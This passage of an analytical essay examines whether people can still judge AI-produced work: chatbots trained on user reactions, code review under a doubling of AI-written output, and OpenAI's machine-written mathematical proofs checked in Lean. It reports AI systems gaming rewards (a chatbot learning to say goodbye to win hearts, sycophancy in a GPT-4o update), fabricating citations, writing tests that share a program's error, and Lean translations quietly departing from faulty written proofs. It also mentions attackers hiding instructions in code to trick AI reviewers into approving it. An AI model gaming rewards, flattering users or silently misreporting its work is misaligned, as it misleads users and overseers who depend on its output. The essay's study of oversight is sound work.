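But the study did not establish that a reward had taught the models to fabricate citations. Before collecting the data, Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. The trained models may have been better at following instructions, including an instruction to supply sources they did not know. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changed with it. A non-expert can also easily expose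 most invented citations with a search, so the problem is more that evaluators did not check than that they were unable to judge.

### Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

Chandna and colleagues distinguish the paid annotators used in ordinary RLHF from the users of a product. They accept that optimising for users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in practice.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether users would give a chatbot's message a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this prediction no weight, a small weight or a larger one, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

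The version with the most weight on Love received 28% more of these reactions than the version with none, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower. That score came from another reward model, trained on the judgments of paid annotators, so it isn't ground truth either. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often react at the end of a pleasant conversation. The chatbot learned to end conversations, and in extreme cases it repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was still typing.

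Before this training, the reward model had looked excellent because its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions from real users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But none of those versions had been optimised for the score, so the comparison could not show what optimising for it would do.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later report on chatbots at Meta, describes similar problems with thumbs-up reactions. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a useful clarifying question, so a model of their reactions favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using these reactions as a direct training target and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

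OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers felt the new model was slightly "off", but users in live comparisons liked it, and the company released it. After many users complained about the flattery, OpenAI withdrew the update.

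None of these cases shows a full judgement gap. A user who clicks on a heart is saying that she liked a message, not that she has checked it, and she is a good judge of what she likes. The flaws were also easy to recognise once people looked for them, so the companies could correct them. But the cases do confirm that training in a real product can increase approval by increasing whatever tends to accompany it, even when the developers did not intend this and used other rewards to prevent it.

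Approval of a live product can also rise because users change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) notes that a chatbot can steer people towards requests it handles well, for instance by offering an easy follow-up task. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. If users send equal numbers of each, its overall success rate is 70%. If they gradually ask fewer hard questions until three in four requests are easy, the rate rises to 80%, although the model is no better at either kind. Reporting success on each kind separately would reveal this, but only if someone can still tell which hard answers were right.

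## Code review at a company that doubled its output

A developer who wants to change a shared program usually opens a *pull request*, a proposed change that another developer reads before anyone merges it into the main code. The reviewer can approve the change, ask for improvements or reject it. Reviewers increasingly judge code written by AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

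### What reviewers are meant to catch

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, takes four goals of review from Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of Microsoft: finding defects, enforcing style standards, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of changes to the code. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review.

Reviewers were not especially good at finding defects even when people wrote all the code. Bacchelli and Bird found that most comments concerned style, small improvements and what the author had intended. A 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, also about Microsoft, concluded that reviews rarely catch deep errors of logic. But *Comprehension Audits* cites a 2014 study of open-source projects in which changes that drew more participation from reviewers had fewer defects after release, though careful teams may also do more of everything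 else that prevents defects. A fair assessment of AI-era review would therefore compare it with earlier review, which already missed many defects.

### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that rapidly adopted AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. It gave the researchers its records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, but took no part in the analysis.

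The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and in their main estimate, AI increased output about 1.5 times. They can't be sure of the exact size because developers chose when to start. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median one grew from 35 lines to 61. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

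| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with no human review roughly tripled, but their number grew about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests the company produced in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 it was producing about 310 in the same time, and about 99 of them had none.

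By the same calculation, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose from about 39 to about 65. But the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

A silent approval is hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to object to, or may have approved the change with barely a look. This leaves a range of estimates for how much weaker the human check became. A pull request that nobody reviews goes through whether it is good or bad, so it adds nothing to t − f, the difference between the approval rates for good and bad work. If reviewers judged as well as before whenever they looked, the average t − f across all pull requests fell by about a quarter, in line with the drop from 89% to 68%. If silent approvals carried no information, it fell by nearly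 half, in line with the drop from 39% to 21%.

Reviewers gave AI-written code at least as much scrutiny as other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those with the AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Review seems to have thinned because of the volume of work rather than because reviewers placed special trust in AI.

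Waiting times also rose for the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review. Before the surge, these took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That minimum peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Waiting times across the whole company recovered, but only because fewer pull requests went through a commented review.

### Two readings of a flat revert rate

The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which cancel an earlier change, fell slightly, although one might expect it to rise if weaker review had let in many more faults. The merge rate also held up fairly well, but it is a weak measure of quality once the check before merging has become more lenient.

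One reading is that the code was sound, either because the AI wrote it well or because the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. The other is that more faults got in and nobody noticed them. The revert rate can't separate these readings because it is the product of three quantities:

share reverted = share faulty × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults that developers fix by reverting

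Suppose that 4% of changes are faulty, and that people notice half of the faults and revert a quarter of the changes in which they notice one. The revert rate is then 0.5%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% and people notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 0.5%.

How plausible this is depends on the kind of fault. If a change crashes the program, customers complain whether or not anyone read the code, so flat reverts are decent evidence against a surge of crashes. They are much weaker evidence against security holes, reports that are wrong by 2%, or code so tangled that next year's changes will take twice as long. People often find faults like these by reading code, and they were doing less of that.

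The study's other evidence on code quality is mixed. He and colleagues estimate from their model that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. The extra fixes could be repairs to new AI-written code, or AI may have made it easier to clear a backlog of old bugs. He and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They did find that in the week or two after an AI-written change went in, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But this test can't match a fix to the files that needed it, and it misses faults that surface months later or that somebody else repairs. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

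Better records would settle part of the question. An issue tracker would show when customers reported each fault and how serious it was. The history of individual lines would show whether a fix changed code from last month or from 2012. Neither would reveal faults that nobody has noticed. To find those, specialists could re-examine a random sample of merged changes from 2024 and 2026 without knowing which year each came from. To distinguish a 4% share of faulty changes from an 8% share at three standard deviations, they would need about 630 changes from each year, or about 1,300 if they found only half of the faults. That is a lot of work, but the company merges thousands of changes a month.

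The company could also plant known faults in some pull requests and count how many get through. This would measure the false approval rate directly, but the company would need a reliable way to remove the faults afterward. Or it could randomly assign pull requests to human review or to automated review alone, then compare the defects a year later.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI review agents on pull requests that had introduced bugs which people later confirmed and fixed. Counting its top five comments, the best agent, using Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. The second figure is impressive because those bugs had got past whatever review took place at the time, but it is lower than the first, which suggests that bugs people tend to miss are harder for the agent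 too. The test included only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so the scores don't measure how well the agent finds the rest. The company's own automated reviewers may well have been worse, because Claude Opus 5 is newer than the models its developers were using.

### Comments in open-source projects

One company with unlimited AI budgets may be unusual. *Comprehension Audits* looks for the same trend in public code, using 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were widely used, with the nine months to June 2026. Between the two periods, the amount of code that the typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%.

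In pull requests that people reviewed, human comments per thousand lines fell between early 2024 and June 2026, to 36% of their initial level for changes with traces of AI use and 46% for changes without. The two rates also converged, perhaps because many changes without traces were AI-written too. The study could detect AI use in only 17% of pull requests and treats this figure as a minimum.

The total number of comments can hold steady or rise even when comments per line fall. If contributors submit 2.8 times as much code and reviewers comment on each line 36 to 46% as often, the total stays about the same or rises by up to a third. This estimate is rough because it applies a typical contributor's growth to a pooled average, but it resembles what happened at the company, where each reviewer commented about as often as before on much more code. AI-written code also tends to be wordier, and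 padding needs fewer comments than dense logic.

The evidence is less clear on whether reviewers skip AI-written changes altogether. Pull requests with traces of AI had a review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than that of other pull requests, which held steady at about 80%. But the gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, regardless of how many pull requests they open. A few very productive people probably account for it, and some may be senior developers whose work would have been merged without review anyway.

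Review rates really are low for the 42 accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% at the low point later on. (In repositories that stayed active throughout, the fall was smaller, to around 40%.)

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a trend in the opposite direction. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents in its GitHub sample had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, which is typical for human-written pull requests. Project teams seem to have been careless with agents' work at first and then started treating it like human work.

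But Agarwal and colleagues found that conclusions about independent review depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. So the share of changes reviewed can rise while each review becomes more superficial.

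### Too little time or too little skill

Most of these findings suggest that reviewers lacked time. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the median pull request grew by about 70%. If the company's developers had been spending the usual 10 to 15% of their hours on review, and reading time grows with length, reading everything as carefully as before would have taken them 14 to 21 hours a week. The company could have paid for those hours but chose to spend them on writing more code. *Comprehension Audits* predicts that at AI laboratories, too, volume will overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes code that experts can't understand.

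The company's records don't show whether its reviewers could have judged the code they approved without comment. Finding out would require an experiment in which researchers give people AI-written code with known faults and count how many they catch. Wen and colleagues' programming task was similar, but its reviewers were students checking solutions to short puzzles, not employees reviewing changes to a program they work on every day.

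*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether people review code differently when they believe AI wrote it. Developers who knew Python reviewed four files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file, while the researchers tracked their eye movements. Some saw a header saying that an AI tool had generated certain passages, and others saw the same passages without it. The label made people take longer but not look more closely. That fits the longer review times at the company, but an experiment that changes only the label can't show how well people find the mistakes AI actually makes.

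Developers describe problems with code review that more time would not entirely solve. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used language models to label a sample of 3,100, and then built a theory by hand of how AI affects review. In this theory, heavy workloads make reviewers skim, and polished code makes them less careful because people tend to take tidy, conventional code as a sign of competence. And when no person formed the intention behind a piece of code, reviewers have nobody to ask why it works as it does and can't easily check it against its purpose, even with full effort.

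The last of these is closest to a judgement gap. But a good written specification would close much of it, so the reviewer may lack information as much as skill. These are also opinions, many from enthusiasts and companies that sell review tools. Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as a set of claims for others to test.

Reviewers who are short of time can also lose skill. *Comprehension Audits* cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse at understanding, reading and debugging the code, and were not significantly faster on average. The developers in the sample of 3,100 documents describe a similar loop, in which people who skim for a year know the program less well and have less practice at spotting faults. If this is right, the company could not restore its old standard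 of review just by giving everyone back the time they used to have.

*Comprehension Audits* quotes several staff at AI laboratories who have started to say similar things in public. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to own work that models drive, and that he barely looks at raw code. A colleague who posts under the name "roon" says that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago, but now have to ask another copy of the model to read it. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I don't understand why". These are remarks by individuals, and they were quoted in a paper whose case for more oversight they support. They don't establish how much code goes unread at either company, but Selsam's remark suggests that ability and willingness are declining together.

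### Tests instead of reading

Developers who don't read the code can still run it. For example, one engineer supervised while AI ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, moving 535,496 lines in 11 days. Reading all of them in that time would have meant reading 34 lines a minute, day and night, so the engineer's confidence in the result can't have come from a careful reading of every line.

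A port is unusually well suited to testing because the old program already does what the new one should do. Anyone can run both on the same input and compare the results without understanding either language. This provides something close to ground truth, but only for the inputs somebody tries, and it doesn't show whether people will be able to maintain the new code.

Most changes are supposed to make a program do something new, so there is no old version to compare with. Somebody has to decide what counts as correct and write tests for it. Much of the case for trusting AI with code rests on such tests. Monperrus points to SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, where an AI's solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. Early systems solved about 2% of the problems, and the best now solve over 80%.

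Some of those tests are unreliable. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in a widely used version of the benchmark, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores. Because the flawed tests lower scores, readers can't tell from a score alone whether it overstates or understates a model's ability.

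Bad code that passes matters more for a company that relies on tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has asked the maintainers who decide what goes into open-source projects whether they would merge AI-written patches that pass the tests, and often they would not. Passing a test shows that the code does one particular thing, but maintainers also care whether it fits the rest of the program and whether people can change it later. A 2025 study by Schreiber and Tippe likewise found that AI-generated code can pass its functional tests and still contain security holes and maintenance problems.

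Relying on tests therefore means that someone has to judge the tests instead of the code. This can save a lot of work, because a list of what a program should do is often shorter and clearer than the program. But when one AI writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. Suppose a shop wants a discount on orders of £50 or more, and the AI gives it only on orders above £50. If the AI also writes a test that expects no discount at exactly £50, the code passes. A shopkeeper who can't program would spot the mistake at once if she saw that test in plain English. She would be less able to judge a test of how the system handles two payments arriving in the same millisecond.

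### Whether people should still review code

Monperrus argues that companies should stop requiring people to review most code. A model can write hundreds of lines of plausible code containing subtle errors that a person reading the changes is unlikely to see. The reviewer approves because the code looks right and the tests pass, so the review gives "no genuine assurance" while delaying everyone's work. He proposes that a separate AI agent review the code instead. People would step in when the agent's confidence is low, and would still approve high-risk changes, new designs, and code for which the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

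The company's records support Monperrus's prediction that reviewers become a bottleneck and start to approve without comment, but they don't show that the approvals were worthless. Monperrus presents no new data, and he supports his claim that reviews of AI-written code become rubber stamps with a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which predates AI coding agents by years. His argument also depends on AI reviewers being better than the humans they replace. He concedes that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, and that an attacker can hide instructions in the code to trick the reviewer into approving it. He proposes using several different models, training them to admit uncertainty, and adding specialised ones for security.

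His plan to reserve human reviewers for high-risk changes would give them far less practice with ordinary ones. High-risk changes are often the hardest to judge, and reviewers would probably get worse at judging them without regular practice.

Automated review doesn't necessarily free up people's time either. Xu, Medappa and Tunc's *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer after its launch in February 2025. People's pull requests got through review faster, but those from automated accounts took longer, and maintainers at first faced a sharp rise in submissions and a heavier workload. Over time people submitted fewer pull requests, while the increase from automated accounts persisted. A person still made the final decision in these projects, and Monperrus would presumably reply that this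 step should be removed.

*Comprehension Audits* agrees that approval without understanding is meaningless, but draws the opposite conclusion, that AI laboratories should make sure their staff understand the work. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or software and, at short notice, spend about ninety minutes questioning the people responsible for it. Those people could use AI to navigate the code but not to answer the questions. They would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their choices, but not why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody fully understands that. If they failed, the laboratory would have to pause every release that depended on that work until they fixed the problem.

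Auditors would need to examine only a random sample of contributions. If the people responsible would fail on a quarter of all contributions, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits.

No laboratory has tried this yet. The proposed pilot would need two full-time auditors for about three months, and if it found no problems, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for access or income may hesitate to fail it, and a laboratory competing with others has reasons to weaken the process. The proposed safeguards are an independent review board and, eventually, legal requirements. Staff would get short notice of the meeting because they might otherwise cram for it.

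An audit of this kind tests the evaluators rather than the code. A team can understand its work thoroughly and still be wrong, and the proposed grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding. But an audit could show whether a reviewer who approved a change without comment knew what she was approving, which neither the revert rate nor the number of comments can show. If reviewers don't understand the code because they lack time, the threat of a failed audit would give a laboratory a reason to pay for the extra hours. If nobody can understand the code, the team would fail and the work would have to stop, provided the auditors understood it well enough to recognise a wrong answer.

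The two proposals differ most over whether a company can know that its automated reviewers are good enough once its own people no longer understand the code. Monperrus relies on benchmarks and on reviewers that report their own confidence. Benchmarks need confirmed bugs, and so far people have confirmed them. A company that stopped reading its code could still test its reviewers on old bugs, planted bugs and failures that customers report. But it would have few new examples of faults that cause no obvious failure and that only a knowledgeable reader would have found.

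## Hundreds of machine-written mathematical proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. For fewer than half of the main results, it also supplied a proof that a computer program can check step by step. For the others, a specialist has to read the argument and decide whether it is right.

### What OpenAI released

The model used an average of only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or the equivalent in computing, for each result, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

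The manuscripts include one claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of what computers can work out efficiently, and another of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims, and that the advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed them.

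About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and accepts that some results without a Lean proof may be faulty.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to the blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs or clarify assumptions.

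In late November Infobae summarised mathematicians' comments on the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought more highly of how the ones he had looked at cited other people's work. These are impressions from reading some of the manuscripts, and none of the three claimed to have refereed the collection.

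### How a proof checker works

A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Take the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A proof might run as follows:

1. The expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1).
2. (x − 1)² is a square, so it is never negative.
3. x + 1 is not negative, because x is at least −1.
4. Multiplying two numbers that are not negative gives a number that is not negative.

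To check this in Lean, someone writes the claim and the steps in Lean's language. Lean expands them into much smaller steps. A small core program, the *kernel*, then tests each one against the basic rules of logic. If step 1 had a wrong sign, the kernel would reject the proof. It applies the same rules whether the proof came from a professor or an unreliable AI. A person who can't follow the argument can still run the check and rely on the result if the kernel is sound.

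Lean's check has a few loopholes. The keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap in a proof, and authors can add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A convincing check has to exclude both, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen note in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). Lean's kernel could also contain a bug, but a second kernel written by other people can repeat the check.

OpenAI had published ten earlier results in August, in a 249-page document. Each came with a formal proof that a machine can re-check, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts the check needs to examine only the formal statements and the definitions behind them, not the arguments.

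Lean's false approval rate, f, is therefore close to zero when the question is whether a formal statement follows from its definitions. Its true approval rate, t, depends on how much work people or models put into translating proofs into Lean, since a proof may be sound even if it has no Lean version.

### When the formal statement is misleading

Lean checks the statement it receives, which may differ from the one its author had in mind. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Nobody has proved it. Someone might formalise it like this:

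*For every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4.*

This statement is flawed because Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero. In Lean, 23 − 29 is 0, and its square is less than 4. Any two primes larger than N therefore satisfy the condition, provided p is the smaller one. The statement looks right because, with ordinary subtraction, squaring the difference makes the order of the two primes irrelevant, and primes above 2 are all odd, so two different ones must be at least 2 apart.

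The formal statement then follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and a careless author could wrongly claim to have proved the twin prime conjecture. Writing the condition as p = q + 2 would fix the problem.

Division can mislead in a similar way. Suppose someone asks for whole numbers a, b and c such that

a/b + b/c + c/a = 1

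No positive numbers satisfy this. The three fractions multiply to 1, so at least one of them is 1 or more, and the other two push the total above 1. But Lean defines division by zero as zero. If the author forgets to require positive numbers, a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0 is a solution in Lean, because the fractions are then 1, 0 and 0.

These conventions are deliberate. They give every expression a value, which saves authors from repeatedly proving that a denominator isn't zero. Regular Lean users know about them and would probably catch both examples. A statement from current research is harder to inspect because it may depend on dozens of definitions, each built on others. A reader needs to know both Lean and the field to judge it.

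Projects that use Lean take precautions against this risk. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* describes a library of open problems where contributors are encouraged to report and correct wrong formalisations. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems verifies solutions automatically, but new problems are carefully reviewed before they join the benchmark.

If people agree on the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it, a model can't swap in an easier one. People may not always have done this here. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the more specialised questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If the same model also formalised them, it could have built the same misunderstanding into both the statement and the proof, as an AI can when it writes both a program and its tests.

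Lean also can't check whether a result is new or worth having. One of the manuscripts claims a faster way of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), lowering the exponent that describes how the work grows with the size of the table from about 2.37 to 2.25. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician whom thezvi quotes, compares this to a record-breaking long jump. But according to another summary in the same post, nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice. Its value therefore depends on what a person wants from it.

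### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about ninety years mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that such a flow can break down, and published a written proof and a Lean version.

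*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours and that the Lean version took another 17. The proof covers a fluid driven by a smooth outside force and leaves open the versions without such a force, which are what most people mean by "the Navier–Stokes problem". According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI says it has proved two of the statements in the official description of the prize problem, and what the proof settles depends on which two.

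Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the Navier-Stokes problem as solved on the day of the announcement. Shortly afterwards, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the institute that awards the prize had not accepted it.

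Bastounis and colleagues then found that parts of the written proof did not match the Lean version. One step limits the size of a solution and its derivatives (its rates of change) using the derivatives of the input. The written proof needs m + 4 derivatives of the input to control m derivatives of the solution. The corresponding Lean theorems are weaker because they need m + 5. In another step, about the fluid's pressure, the two versions use different arguments and reach different bounds.

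Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but say that it gives no assurance about the written proof in the paper. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

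The mismatch probably arose from how AI translates proofs into Lean. The AI uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its Lean version until the kernel accepts it. The kernel doesn't compare the Lean version with the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the expression x³ − x² − x + 1 from the earlier example. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. This factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Anyone who saw the written proof next to the successful Lean check might reasonably have believed that the written proof was correct too.

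This also limits what a model could learn from the check. If developers reward it whenever Lean accepts its formal proof, it will get better at formal proofs. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the written version is correct, and that is the version most mathematicians will read.

AI can help with the hard task of comparing the two versions. GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to find each of the two mismatches and cite the relevant pages and lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues then checked them by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. Using the model as a critic had turned the problem into one that specialists could judge, but judging it still required their expertise.

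They also argue that no computer program could guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because some texts are ambiguous in ways that depend on facts no program can work out. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't prevent people from checking a particular translation. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't avoid the problem, because someone would then have to check the English against the Lean.

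### Reading the proofs that Lean has not checked

If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results had no Lean proof. OpenAI wrote of an earlier set of research problems that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review" (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). International Business Times reports that such review usually takes months or years for major results.

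In a narrow field, only a few people know the subject well enough to referee papers, so the same people must referee all of them. Suppose ten such people will each review two papers a year, and every paper needs two reviewers. The field can then handle ten papers a year. If ten machine-written manuscripts arrive on one day, reviewing them would use up the year's capacity and leave none for papers by human colleagues.

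If two referees each spent forty hours on every unchecked main result, the work would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly ten years for one person working full-time. Forty hours is a guess, and a difficult proof could take far longer. The writing also affects how hard a proof is to check. Infobae reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. He presumably knew the problem well, so even a willing specialist may be unable to judge a proof.

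thezvi takes a more hopeful view. Many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, he argues, so the model's own checking must be fairly good or they would have found many more by now. This is reasonable evidence about the famous results, which attract a lot of readers. It is much weaker for an obscure manuscript that nobody has opened. Three withdrawals out of 722 is an error rate of 0.4%, but only if people have read all the others properly.

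The share of wrong proofs also depends on how OpenAI selected the manuscripts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and writes a wrong proof for each of the other 3,600. A very good screening process approves 90% of the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones. That leaves 360 correct proofs and 72 wrong ones, so one in six published proofs is wrong even though t − f is 0.88. The errors in those proofs will also tend to be the hardest to spot. The share of wrong proofs would be lower if the model admitted failure more often. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate this share more realistically.

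Errors can also spread within a family, as the sign error did. A specialist who finds one can remove several bad results at once, but if she misses it, later manuscripts that depend on the same construction may look like independent support for one another.

Specialists could estimate the error rate by refereeing a random sample of the unchecked results. OpenAI says it will add more Lean proofs as it obtains them, and those could provide similar evidence with less effort. OpenAI would need to record how often translating a proof into Lean exposed a gap in the written argument, because if a model repaired gaps without reporting them, the original manuscripts would look better than they were.

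Outsiders cannot check some of the results. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists studies it. The committee says it wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Even with the whole text, its members may not have the expertise to judge that.

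### How far formal checking can go

If people agree on the formal statement, a Lean proof closes nearly all of the judgement gap about whether it is true. A reader who can't follow the argument can rely on the proof as safely as a specialist can. She still needs someone to explain what the statement means, and the check won't give her the understanding that mathematicians usually want from a proof. Hindustan Times reported that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, complained at a meeting in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

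The benefit for training could be large. Terence Tao said in 2025 that "you can't hire enough humans to grade" long proofs for training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A kernel can grade as many formal proofs as a model can produce, without becoming more likely to accept an invalid one. A model could still exploit a badly written problem statement, so developers need to check the problems they train it on.

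This method requires a precise statement of the goal and fixed rules for deciding whether the work meets it. Few other tasks have both, though parts of software do. A programmer can state that a sorting program must return the same items in increasing order, and a proof checker can confirm that it does so for every input, including those nobody has tested. It is much harder to define precisely what makes a website easy to use or a program easy for the next developer to change.

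Most other work has a more basic difficulty, because formal rules alone can't establish that it is correct. No agreed set of rules determines whether a Japanese contract means the same as the English one. The case for a medical treatment may follow logically from assumptions about the body, but the treatment can still fail because one of them is false. A proof checker could confirm the statistics in a paper on that treatment, but someone would still have to judge whether the researchers measured the right thing in the right patients.

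## AI-produced research judged by specialists

In research, the evaluator is usually a specialist in the same field. Others rely on specialists for the ground truth, so when specialists can't judge a piece of work, there is often nobody better to ask.

### Two papers written in six days

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the people who had spent months on the same questions could grade the results.

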